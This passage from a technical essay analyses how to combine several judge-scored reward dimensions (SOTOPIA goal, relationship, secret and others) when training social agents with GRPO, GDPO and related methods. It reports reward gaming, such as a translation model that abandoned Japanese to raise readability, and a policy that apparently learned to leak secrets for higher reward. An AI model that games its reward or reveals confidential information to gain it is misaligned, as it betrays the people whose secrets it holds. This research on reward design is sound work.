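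The choice of scaling method can greatly change how much a point on one dimension counts relative to a point on another. Suppose goal completion and believability are both scored from 0 to 10, but goal scores in a dataset have a standard deviation of 2 and believability scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. If we rescale by nominal range, a point of believability counts as much as a point of goal completion. If we divide by the standard deviations, it counts five times as much.

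All four methods preserve the relative size of gaps, so a step from 5 to 6 counts as much as a step from 8 to 9. This makes sense only if each point on the judge's scale represents the same amount of improvement. SOTOPIA's guidance suggests that it doesn't, since an ordinary agreement can earn the first point on the relationship dimension, but strangers must become best friends to earn the fifth.

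One way to avoid this assumption is to ignore the size of the gaps between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes group ordinal policy optimisation (GOPO), which ranks the samples in a group and trains on the ranks alone. Goal scores of 9, 7, 6 and 6 would then have the same effect as 7.1, 7, 6 and 6. But ranks don't help much with several dimensions, because adding ranks treats one place in the believability ranking as equal to one place in the goal ranking, even if the believability scores are almost identical.

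### Seven ranges of equal width

Rescaling by nominal range turns out to change nothing in SOTOPIA-EVAL. The seven scales start and end at different numbers, but each is 10 points wide. Their lower ends are 0 (three times), -5 (twice) and -10 (twice), which add up to -30, and their upper ends add up to 40. The plain average of the seven scores, $\bar{x}$, can therefore lie anywhere from -30/7 (about -4.29) to 40/7 (about 5.71). Rescaling each score $x_d$ by its range and then averaging gives

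$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\frac{x_d - L_d}{10} \;=\; \frac{\bar{x}}{10} - \frac{1}{70}\sum_{d=1}^{7} L_d \;=\; \frac{\bar{x}}{10} + \frac{3}{7}$$

The rescaled average is the plain average divided by 10, plus 3/7. It runs from 0 to 1 but ranks agents in the same order as the plain average.

The starting points of the scales still matter when comparing averages from different papers. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* lists financial benefit as running from 0 to 10 instead of -5 to 5, and so gives the average a range of -25/7 to 45/7. This may only be a slip in the description, since the paper refers readers to the original prompts. If a judge did use the shifted scale, every average would rise by 5/7, or about 0.71, which is more than the 0.64-point gap between Yu and colleagues' best policy and behaviour cloning on SOTOPIA-hard.

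### Influence depends on spread

Scoring all seven dimensions on the same range gives them equal nominal weight, but a dimension can affect a ranking only if the policies score differently on it. Yu and colleagues report all seven scores for ten policies on SOTOPIA-hard. The table shows the lowest and highest policy average on each dimension.

| Dimension | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
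| Knowledge | 3.37 | 6.06 | 2.69 |
| Goal completion | 5.61 | 7.81 | 2.20 |
| Relationship | 1.82 | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.31 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| Secret | -0.26 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Believability | 8.81 | 9.01 | 0.20 |
| Social rules | -0.19 | -0.01 | 0.18 |

Goal completion varies eleven times as much as believability, so it has far more influence on which policy ranks first. Knowledge has the most influence, which most readers of an overall score probably wouldn't expect. The ten policies all come from the same 7-billion-parameter model. A comparison of very different models would probably show more variation in believability.

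In training, the relevant spread is the one among the samples in a group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage when GRPO adds up several rewards and then normalises the total:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $R_i$, and $\sigma$ is that of the total. $X_i$ is the sum of $R_i$'s covariances with the other rewards, which measure how much the rewards rise and fall together. The formula follows because the advantage is the total minus a constant, divided by another constant, so each reward has the same correlation with the advantage as with the total.

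If the rewards are uncorrelated, $X_i$ is zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. With standard deviations of 2 for goal completion and 0.4 for believability, the total has a standard deviation of 2.04. The advantage then correlates at 0.98 with goal completion and at 0.20 with believability. Believability would need five times the weight of goal completion to have the same influence.

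Ichihara and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice by training small models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy, and the other, which varied more, measured readability. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered only in English. GPT-4o-mini chose its output over the untrained model's only 35.6 percent of the time.

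They fix this by normalising each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. The same Llama model trained this way scored 0.69 on readability and 0.66 on accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini chose its output 68.8 percent of the time.

### Rescaling by the observed minimum and maximum

Yu and colleagues equalise their three rewards differently, with the observed range. For each dimension $d$, they find the lowest reward $m_d$ and the highest reward $M_d$, and use these to rescale the reward of turn $t$. The turn's final reward is an average over all $N$ dimensions, with weights $w_d$:

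$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} w_d\,\frac{r_{t,d} - m_d}{M_d - m_d}$$

*Sotopia-RL* takes the two extremes from a set of turns, but neither its main text nor its appendix specifies whether that set is one conversation or the whole training set. The difference matters. Suppose a three-turn conversation has goal rewards of 8, 4 and 0 and relationship rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and both dimensions have a weight of 1.

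| | Goal reward | Relationship reward | Rescaled goal | Rescaled relationship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second turn | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Third turn | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

When the extremes come from this one conversation, the third turn scores higher than the second. The third turn did nothing for the goal, but its lead of 0.2 on relationship counts for twice as much as the second turn's lead of 4 on the goal. If the extremes came from a training set in which goal rewards run from 0 to 10 and relationship rewards from 0 to 4, the three turns would average about 0.43, 0.21 and 0.04, and the second would stay well ahead of the third.

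Yu and colleagues multiply the episode's score by the turn's importance before rescaling. The order matters for scales that include negative numbers, because rescaling shifts the scores, which is harmless when they are only added but not when they are multiplied. Suppose an episode ends with a relationship score of -4, and the judge gives the buyer's insult a weight of 1 and a remark about the weather a weight of 0. Multiplying first gives the insult -4 and the remark 0, so the insult correctly scores lower. If we first rescaled the -4 by its nominal range of -5 to 5, it would become 0.1, and the insult would score higher than the remark.

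The observed range is also sensitive to outliers. If relationship scores normally run from 0 to 3, a one-point difference becomes 0.33 after rescaling. If a single episode ends in a fistfight and scores -5, a one-point difference between any other episodes shrinks to 0.125. The standard deviation would hardly change, because one episode among hundreds contributes little to it.

When every score on a dimension is the same, the minimum equals the maximum and the formula divides zero by zero. This can easily happen with secrets, since several of Yu and colleagues' policies averaged 0.00 on that dimension because they almost never revealed one. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same problem, which the small constant in the denominator solves. With the constant, a format reward that is 1 for every sample, an example from *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*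 (2026), becomes a harmless 0. However, the constant is much too small to help when scores are nearly identical, as believability scores usually are.

Yu and colleagues added believability to their reward as a fourth, equally weighted dimension. The policy's goal score on SOTOPIA-hard fell from 7.81 to 6.30, worse than behaviour cloning, and even its believability score fell, from 9.01 to 8.78. They suggest that believability has little to do with reaching the goal and interferes with the reward model.

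Rescaling may have contributed. Nearly every episode gets about 9 for believability, so a turn's reward on that dimension is roughly 9 times its importance rating. The reward therefore depends almost entirely on the judge's opinion of which utterances produced the score. Rescaling then gives these rewards the same 0 to 1 range as the goal rewards.

### Normalising each reward before adding them

The best-known method for normalising several rewards is GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, introduced in January 2026. *GDPO* later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It normalises each reward within the group, as Ichihara and colleagues do, and adds a second step:

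$$A_j = \sum_{d=1}^{n} w_d\,\frac{r_{d,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{d,1},\dots,r_{d,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{d,1},\dots,r_{d,G})}, \qquad \hat{A}_j = \frac{A_j - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The first formula adds up the normalised rewards of sample $j$, with optional weights $w_d$. The second normalises these sums across all the groups in a training batch, so that the updates don't grow as designers add rewards. The sums in each group already average zero, so subtracting the batch mean changes nothing and the step only divides every sum by the same number. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge.

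The argument for GDPO is that adding rewards before normalising them discards information. Suppose two samples are each scored pass or fail on whether the buyer met the target price and whether it stayed polite, and one sample fails both tests. If the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, which ought to be a stronger signal. But normalising the totals gives -0.7071 and 0.7071 in both cases. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation of two samples leaves only the sign of their difference.

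Normalising each reward first keeps the two cases apart. A sample that wins on one reward gets 0.7071, while one that wins on both gets 0.7071 twice, or 1.4142. (These figures divide by the number of samples minus one. The other convention gives 1 and 2.)

Normalising each reward separately does not recover every distinction between samples. Liu and colleagues give an example of three samples that each total 1, where the first two pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. With equal weights, GDPO would give all three an advantage of zero, contrary to their statement that the advantages would be non-zero, because each sample's two normalised rewards are equal and opposite.

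A better argument for GDPO applies when samples that score higher on one dimension tend to score lower on another. Suppose four samples have goal scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9 and relationship scores of 4, 2, 0 and -1. The totals are 7, 7, 7 and 8. Normalising these totals gives the last sample an advantage of 1.5 for a one-point lead, because the opposing differences mostly cancel and leave a small standard deviation. Normalising each dimension separately and then adding the results gives 0.08, -0.05, -0.18 and 0.15, which better reflects that the four samples are about equally good. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* also lists this cancellation among its reasons for using GDPO.

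Liu and colleagues compared the two orders on calling software tools, solving maths problems and writing code. Some of their results:

| Task | Model | Measure | Adding first (GRPO) | Normalising first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.18% | 32.81% |
| Tool calls | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct format | 76.33% | 80.66% |
| Tool calls | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 39.20% | 40.87% |
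| Maths (AIME) | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Maths (AIME) | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Maths (AIME) | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Code (Taco), two rewards | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 45.1% | 48.4% |
| Code (Taco), three rewards | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Code (Taco), three rewards | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Programs with bugs | 30.0% | 28.0% |

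The tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs. In maths, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons but higher accuracy in only 10. On AIME, a hard maths competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8 percent before any training, so GDPO's gain there was shorter answers with no loss of accuracy. In coding, which used three rewards, the two methods' programs passed about the same number of tests, and GDPO's had fewer bugs.

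Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues tested this on tool calls with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the model never learned the required format, scoring 0 percent. The format reward was at most 1, while the correctness reward ran from -3 to 3, so the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward.

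These experiments scored answers with a program rather than a social judge. The program checked the format, counted the tokens and ran the tests, and it would return the same result if it checked the same answer again. If one sample out of four breaks the format, the difference is real and it is reasonable to magnify it. But if a social judge gives one sample an 8 for believability and the other three a 9, the difference may just be noise in the judge's scoring.

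### When the spread is mostly noise

Suppose the buyer plays the chair sale four times and gets goal scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9. The judge gives the first three episodes a 9 for believability and the last one an 8. The table shows the advantages under both orders. It uses the same standard-deviation convention as Liu and colleagues' example and omits GDPO's batch step, which can't change the advantages' ranking or signs.

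| Sample | Goal | Believability | Normalised goal | Normalised believability | Normalising first | Adding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | -1.16 | 0.50 | -0.66 | -1.24 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | -0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 | -0.34 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 1.16 | -1.50 | -0.34 | 1.01 |

When we normalise first, the sale with the best outcome gets a negative advantage, so training makes the buyer's behaviour in it less probable. It ranks below the second sale, which scored four points lower on the goal. If the judge had given it a 9 for believability, like the others, that dimension would have contributed nothing and the sale's advantage would have been 1.16. When we add first, the same one-point difference only lowers its advantage from 1.16 to 1.01.

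The size of the drop doesn't matter either. If the last sample had got a 2 for believability because the buyer forgot who it was halfway through, its normalised score would still have been -1.50. In a group of four, one low score alongside three equal higher ones always normalises to -1.50. GDPO therefore preserves how many rewards a sample wins on, but can lose all information about how much it wins or loses by.

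A fluctuation of this size is plausible because the four believability scores have a variance of only about 0.19, compared with up to 0.6 for goal scores after the trivial edits in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*.

For example, suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on both dimensions, while the true differences between samples have standard deviations of 2 on goal completion and 0.2 on believability. Noise then makes up about 6 percent of the variance in goal scores and 86 percent of the variance in believability scores. If the two dimensions are unrelated, adding the raw scores first gives a total with 11 percent of its variance from noise. Giving both dimensions equal influence raises the noise share to 46 percent.

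*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a single reward. When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the lower bound on the update's error is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. GDPO divides separately for each dimension, including those on which the samples barely differ.

Ichihara and colleagues recognise that rewards should not have equal influence when some are less reliable than others, and suggest weighting each reward by confidence in it. Practical advice on normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, is divided. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls GDPO essential for rewards with very different scales or variances, and shows how to enable it with one setting in TRL, a widely used training library. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which collects logs of failed training runs, warns against normalising every reward blindly. None of its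 four GDPO variants beat the existing baseline, and it attributes the first failure, which used five rewards, to a diluted signal for correct answers. This is weak evidence, since one of the other runs crashed when it ran out of memory.

Some papers already normalise judge-based rewards separately. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO to train on a vision-language model's scores of images. In SOTOPIA, *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* separately normalises two judge-based rewards for the policy's strategies. One rates the strategy from 0 to 7 and the other measures progress towards the goal from 0 to 1, so the first would dominate if the raw numbers were added. Training worked best with a weight of 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second. Both rewards probably vary a good deal between samples, which makes them better candidates for separate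 normalisation than believability.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, propose a compromise that keeps the plain sum of the rewards and changes only what GRPO divides it by:

$$A_j = \frac{\sum_d (r_{d,j} - \bar{r}_d)}{\sqrt{\sum_d\sum_e \rho_{de}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}_d$ is the group's mean on dimension $d$, and $\rho_{de}$ is the correlation between dimensions $d$ and $e$. The usual denominator is the standard deviation of the total, which depends mostly on the rewards with the largest spread. Correlations have no units, so every reward that varies at all has a comparable effect on the size of the update. Hu and colleagues set the correlations of a constant reward to zero to avoid dividing by zero.

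All the samples in a group share one denominator, so the method can't change their order, and the best chair sale keeps the highest advantage. For the same reason, it doesn't increase the influence of a dimension with little spread. The denominator no longer cancels the units of the scores, so it would make sense to divide SOTOPIA's scores by 10 first.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on code with seven rewards and included GDPO in the test. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks.

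| Model size | Adding first (GRPO) | Normalising first (GDPO) | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO matches GRPO at the three smaller sizes and beats it by 1.6 points at the largest, so its advantage is less general than Liu and colleagues' own results suggest.

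Normalising a judge's scores with fixed constants from a large dataset may be better than using each group's statistics. Ichihara and colleagues tried this for translation, using a mean and standard deviation from an earlier year's data. The results were only slightly worse than with group statistics, and the model did not sacrifice accuracy for readability. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group, but warn that training can become unstable on data with different statistics. The constants can also go out of date as the policy changes.

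With fixed constants, a believability score of 8 among 9s lowers the total much less than a 2 among 9s does. But noise is still a problem if the standard deviation is very small. With dataset standard deviations of 2 for goal completion and 0.4 for believability, the best chair sale would still get a total of about -0.38.

A more direct solution is to ignore a dimension in any group where its scores vary no more than the judge's noise, as the variance threshold in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* does for goal scores. Believability would need its own threshold, based on how much the judge's scores change when it rescores the same episode. Even that paper's threshold of 0.3 would exclude the believability scores in the chair example and restore the best sale's 1.16.

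## Combining the dimensions into one number

Even when all the dimensions share a scale, training requires a single reward. Most researchers use a weighted average, in which each dimension $d$ has a rescaled score $x_d$ and a weight $w_d$:

$$R = \frac{\sum_d w_d\,x_d}{\sum_d w_d}$$

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes adding or averaging the scores as the default for judges that score several criteria. *ALSO* (2026), a method for improving the strategies of social agents, rescales each SOTOPIA dimension to a 0 to 1 range and takes the plain average.

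In a weighted average, a gain of $w_a/w_b$ points on dimension $b$ always makes up for a loss of one point on dimension $a$, no matter what the two dimensions are or how low the score on $a$ already is. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and warns that a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones.

### Selling a secret

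Suppose our buyer has just lost its job, and its profile marks this as a secret. In one sale the buyer keeps the secret and pays 88 dollars. In another it tells the seller, who takes pity and accepts 82. The judge gives the discreet buyer 6 for goal completion, 1 for relationship and 0 for secret, and the leaky buyer 9, 3 and -4. Rescaled from 0 to 1, the scores are 0.6, 0.6 and 1 for the discreet buyer and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for the leaky one. The table shows the reward under several rules, using only these three dimensions.

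| Rule | Discreet buyer | Leaky buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Average with the secret score counted twice | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Minimum of the three scores | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Threshold: no reward unless the secret score is at least 0.9 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Conditional: the goal score counts only if the secret score is at least 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The plain average gives the leaking buyer a higher reward than the discreet one. Counting the secret score twice reverses this, but only because this particular leak didn't raise the goal score enough. If the discreet buyer had scored only 2 on the goal, its reward would be 0.70 and the leaking buyer's would again be higher.

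A large enough weight on the secret score would stop agents from trading leaks for points on other dimensions. The other six dimensions in the average can add up to 60 points, so the secret score would need more than 60 times the weight of each of the others to ensure that they could never offset a one-point leak. But then a one-point error by the judge on secrets would also outweigh all the other scores in the episode.

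### Minimums and thresholds

Taking the minimum makes the reward depend only on the weakest dimension, so a high score elsewhere can't compensate for it. This works badly with SOTOPIA's scales. An ordinary episode scores about 5 on knowledge, or 0.5 after rescaling, which isn't a failure. With all seven dimensions included, the minimum would usually be the knowledge score, and the buyer could lose four points on secrets without changing its reward. Unlike the average, the minimum also depends on where each scale starts.

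A threshold rule cancels the reward when an essential dimension scores too low. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) calculates a weighted sum and multiplies it by 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score between 0.5 and 1. If we treat goal completion and secret-keeping as essential, the leaky buyer gets no reward, because its scores of 0.9 and 0.6 are both between 0.5 and 1. However, a buyer that leaked the same secret but got the chair for 80 dollars would have a perfect goal score and only one score in that range, so it would keep its reward despite the leak. Preventing this requires a separate, stricter threshold for secrets.

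For pass-or-fail criteria, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a simpler option, conjunctive grouping, which combines the judge's verdicts on several criteria into one item that passes only if they all pass. An example is "Paid 85 dollars or less and kept the secret".

All of these rules are sensitive to errors near the cut-off. A buyer who scores -1 on secrets gets 0.9 and keeps the whole reward, while one who scores -2 loses it all. The secret dimension is poorly suited to such a sharp cut-off, since Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores on it correlated with human scores at only 0.22, the lowest of the seven dimensions. A looser threshold would reduce the effect of the judge's mistakes, but it would also leave small leaks unpenalised.

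### Making one reward conditional on another

The conditional rule in the table is gentler, because failing the test cancels only one of the rewards. Liu and colleagues give a formula for it, which is equivalent to

$$\tilde{r}_k = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

The last term is 1 when reward $r_l$ reaches the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise, so reward $r_k$ counts only if $r_l$ reaches $t$. This works only if the scores start at 0. Suppose relationship, on its original scale of -5 to 5, counts only if the buyer reaches its goal. A buyer that has insulted the seller and faces a -3 would then do better to fail at the goal too, since that turns the -3 into a 0.

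Liu and colleagues recommend the rule when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In the maths experiments described earlier, they tried to make the 7-billion-parameter model prioritise correctness by reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. This barely changed the model's behaviour, with the share of overlong answers on AIME moving by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit. The model probably learns to write short answers so easily that even a small reward is enough.

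They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, and overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Changing the weight now also had the expected effect. Across five maths benchmarks, accuracy with GDPO rose on three, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on one, while accuracy with ordinary GRPO rose only on AIME.

In a social simulation, relationship points are probably the easy ones to earn, since a buyer can please the seller by agreeing to every price. Awarding them only when the goal score reaches a minimum would remove that option. Wang and colleagues list over-compromise among the remaining faults of their SocialRL policies and suggest a minimum goal score as future work. The goal score, in turn, should count only if the agent keeps its secret. A buyer that says nothing would keep its secret perfectly, so secrecy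 makes sense as a condition for other rewards but not as a major reward in itself.

Some methods extend this idea to many criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a flat sum treats criteria as unordered, so it builds a graph of which criteria depend on which, then adjusts their scores. For example, a judge might credit our buyer for "agreeing on a delivery date", but that should be worth little if the seller never agreed to sell.

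### What happened when the mix changed

Yu and colleagues trained policies on several combinations of dimensions, all with direct attribution. The table shows the results, along with the secret score on the full set of scenarios. None of the policies received a reward for the secret score.

| Dimensions in the reward | Weights | Goal, SOTOPIA-hard | Goal, full set | Secret, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
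| None (behaviour cloning) | | 6.76 | 7.80 | -0.09 |
| Goal | | 7.21 | 8.11 | -0.06 |
| Relationship | | 7.24 | 8.33 | -0.03 |
| Knowledge | | 6.93 | 7.76 | -0.03 |
| Believability | | 6.93 | 7.94 | -0.03 |
| Goal, knowledge, relationship | 1:1:1 | 7.81 | 8.57 | -0.61 |
| Goal, knowledge, relationship | 1:1:2 | 7.27 | 8.35 | -0.74 |
| Goal, knowledge, relationship | 1:2:1 | 7.41 | 8.45 | -1.18 |
| Goal, knowledge, relationship | 2:1:1 | 7.05 | 8.12 | -1.31 |
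| Goal, knowledge, relationship, believability | 1:1:1:1 | 6.30 | 7.11 | -0.08 |

Weighting the goal, knowledge and relationship rewards equally gave the highest goal scores, beating the goal reward alone by 0.6 points on SOTOPIA-hard. Surprisingly, the relationship reward alone did as well on goals as the goal reward alone. Many SOTOPIA scenarios require the other character's agreement, so a policy that builds a good relationship with its partner will often achieve its goal.

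Yu and colleagues justify the equal weights in their main text by saying that the choice of weights has little impact on performance. In their appendix, however, they say that changing the weights consistently hurts performance, and their results support the second claim. All three unequal mixes scored lower than the equal mix on SOTOPIA-hard, between 7.05 and 7.41. Doubling the weight on the goal gave the lowest goal score of the three, and the resulting policy did worse than one trained on the goal alone.

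The equal-weight policy's advantage is more simply explained by a lucky training run than by the weights themselves. Doubling a dimension's weight should raise the score on that dimension, but doubling the goal weight lowered the goal score, and doubling the relationship weight lowered the relationship score. All three comparisons use the same equal-weight policy, so one lucky run would make every alternative look worse. Training runs also seem to vary enough for this to happen. When Feng and colleagues retrained a policy with Yu and colleagues' code, it scored about half a point below the original, a difference as large as most of the gaps between weightings. Several training runs per weighting would show whether equal weights are better.

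The same caution applies to the damage from adding believability, although that effect is larger and may be partly due to how the method rescales believability scores. Believability can't be harmful in itself, because a policy trained only on believability still beat behaviour cloning on goals. Persona consistency, the closest dimension in SocialRL, was slightly useful there, since removing it lowered goal achievement from 63.3 to 62.0 percent.

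### Why several dimensions might help

If the advantage of the three-dimension mix is real, it may be because averaging makes the labels less noisy. Yu and colleagues report that the combined reward varies less than the separate ones and has a smoother distribution. If the errors in the three labels were independent, averaging would reduce their standard deviation by 42 percent. But the same judge produces all three labels from the same transcript, so the errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the reduction would be only 18 percent.

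To test whether smoother labels explain the improvement, Yu and colleagues had the judge rate utterances on a ten-point scale instead of a three-point one. The goal score fell from 6.74 to 6.44, and they conclude that smoothing can't be the whole explanation. The test doesn't really show this, because averaging several labels removes noise, whereas a finer scale can add it if the judge has to make distinctions it can't make reliably. Both scores are also below behaviour cloning's 6.76. The three-point score is lower than the 7.21 that direct attribution achieved with the goal reward and the 7.81 of the full mix, so the test seems to come from a weaker setup that had no improvement to explain.

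Yu and colleagues prefer the explanation that the dimensions carry complementary information. Training on one dimension often improves the others, but the relationship reward produced the best relationship score and the knowledge reward the best knowledge score, so the labels are related but not interchangeable. This explanation fits the results for the three-dimension mix, but it doesn't explain why adding a fourth dimension that was helpful alone did so much damage. Smoothing doesn't explain it either, since an average of four labels should be smoother than an average of three.

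They also suggest that combining the rewards acts as regularisation by keeping the policy from overfitting to the flaws of any one reward. With the combined reward, the goal score rises more slowly during training but is more stable later. This explanation is plausible because if the reward model scores an utterance too highly on goal, it will not necessarily do the same on relationship and knowledge.

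Yu and colleagues link this to having a better reward model, but one of their tests counts against that explanation. They used each reward model to pick the best of several replies from the behaviour-cloned policy, without further training. The combined model's picks led to a goal score of 6.85, compared with 6.97 for the goal model and 7.04 for the knowledge model. The combined reward may still help in training, but it doesn't seem to make the reward model better at choosing a reply.

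A useful control would be to collect three separate goal labels for every utterance and train on their average. If that policy also reached about 7.8, less noise would be enough to explain the improvement. If it stayed near 7.2, the other dimensions must be contributing more than noise reduction.

### The fall in the secret score

The secret scores in the last column of the table are the most worrying. On the full set, the average fell from -0.09 with behaviour cloning to -0.61 with the equal mix and -1.31 when the goal's weight was doubled. Most episodes score 0, so an average that is small on a scale going down to -10 can still reflect many leaks. If a typical leak scores -5, these averages correspond to about 3 leaks in 180 episodes for behaviour cloning, 22 for the equal mix and 47 for the mix with double goal weight.

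The overall average hides the fall in the secret score. The average rose from 3.55 for behaviour cloning to 3.94 for the equal mix, because the fall lowered it by only 0.07 points and the gains elsewhere were much larger. The tables in Yu and colleagues' main text leave out the secret score, so the fall is visible only in the appendix. Similarly, in *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a benchmark of how well groups of agents share information while respecting privacy, one method had the highest combined score for five of six models, but a different method was the most effective at reducing privacy violations.

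The equal-mix policy may leak more secrets simply because it talks more, which gives it more chances to reveal something. The number of turns can't be the reason, because the policy trained on the goal alone averages almost as many per conversation (19.4 against 19.6) and has a secret score of -0.06. But the equal-mix policy's turns are about 50% longer, so the amount it says could still explain some of the leaks. In one published conversation, it plays a member of a support group who, between tips on social anxiety, mentions enjoying dressing up a pet dog. Yu and colleagues don't present this as a leak, but it is the kind of personal detail that comes out in longer turns.

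The less innocent explanation is that the policy learned to trade secrets for reward. A confession can build trust, as mentioned earlier, and it may also prompt the other character to share something in return. This could also explain why policies trained on a single dimension hardly leak at all. Suppose the policy drafts four replies, and the reward model scores them as follows:

| Reply | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average |
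|---|---|---|---|---|
| An argument about the price | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| A compliment | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| A question about the chair | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| A confession | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

The confession comes second on every dimension, so it wouldn't score highest on any single reward, but it has the highest average. These numbers are invented, and the real results don't fit a simple trade of secrecy for goal score very well, because the policy that leaked most had the lowest goal score of the four trained on this mix. The reward model may still have overestimated the value of a confession.

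There are several ways to tell the explanations apart:

- Count leaks per thousand words. If the rate is the same for every policy, the extra leaks come from extra talk.
- Give the reward model the same reply with and without the secret, keeping the length equal. A higher score for the version with the secret would show that training encouraged leaks. Yu and colleagues have released their reward model, so this would be cheap to do.
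- Replay conversations from just before a leak, with the secret removed from the reply, and see whether the final goal score falls.
- Retrain with a penalty for leaks. If the policy stops leaking and reaches its goals just as often, the secrets weren't buying anything.

Training with a penalty is a reasonable precaution whichever explanation is right. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) does this for hidden-role games by subtracting a term for illegally revealing hidden information:

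$$R = \lambda_{\text{read}} R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_{\text{inf}} R_{\text{inf}} + \lambda_{\text{aux}} R_{\text{aux}} - \lambda_{\text{fmt}} P_{\text{fmt}} - \lambda_{\text{leak}} P_{\text{leak}}$$

The three rewards are for working out the other players' hidden roles, influencing their public behaviour and achieving intermediate events in the game. The penalties are for badly formatted output and leaks. Large enough rewards could still outweigh the penalty for leaking, but the researchers also log every component separately, so a fall like the one in SOTOPIA would be easy to notice.

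### Weights that change during the conversation

The methods described so far give each dimension the same weight in every turn. Wang and colleagues argue that priorities change as a conversation develops. SocialRL is meant to emphasise coherence, persona and rapport in early turns, goal advancement and strategy in middle turns, and a balance between closing the deal and preserving the relationship in late turns.

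The judge chooses the weights itself. In a single call, it reads the scenario, the dialogue so far, the new reply and a default set of weights. It then adjusts the weights to suit the turn, before writing and marking its pass-or-fail criteria. Software then removes unknown dimensions and negative values, caps each weight at 0.5, spreads any excess over the other dimensions and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the judge's weights are unusable, the software uses the defaults for that stage.

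Wang and colleagues compared this with three alternatives, using the same policy and partner models as in the tests described earlier. They measured relationship change on a scale from -1 to 1.

| Weights | Goal achievement | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Set by hand for each stage | 60.4% | 0.487 |
| Best constant weights from a search | 60.9% | 0.468 |
| Chosen by the judge at each turn | 63.3% | 0.516 |

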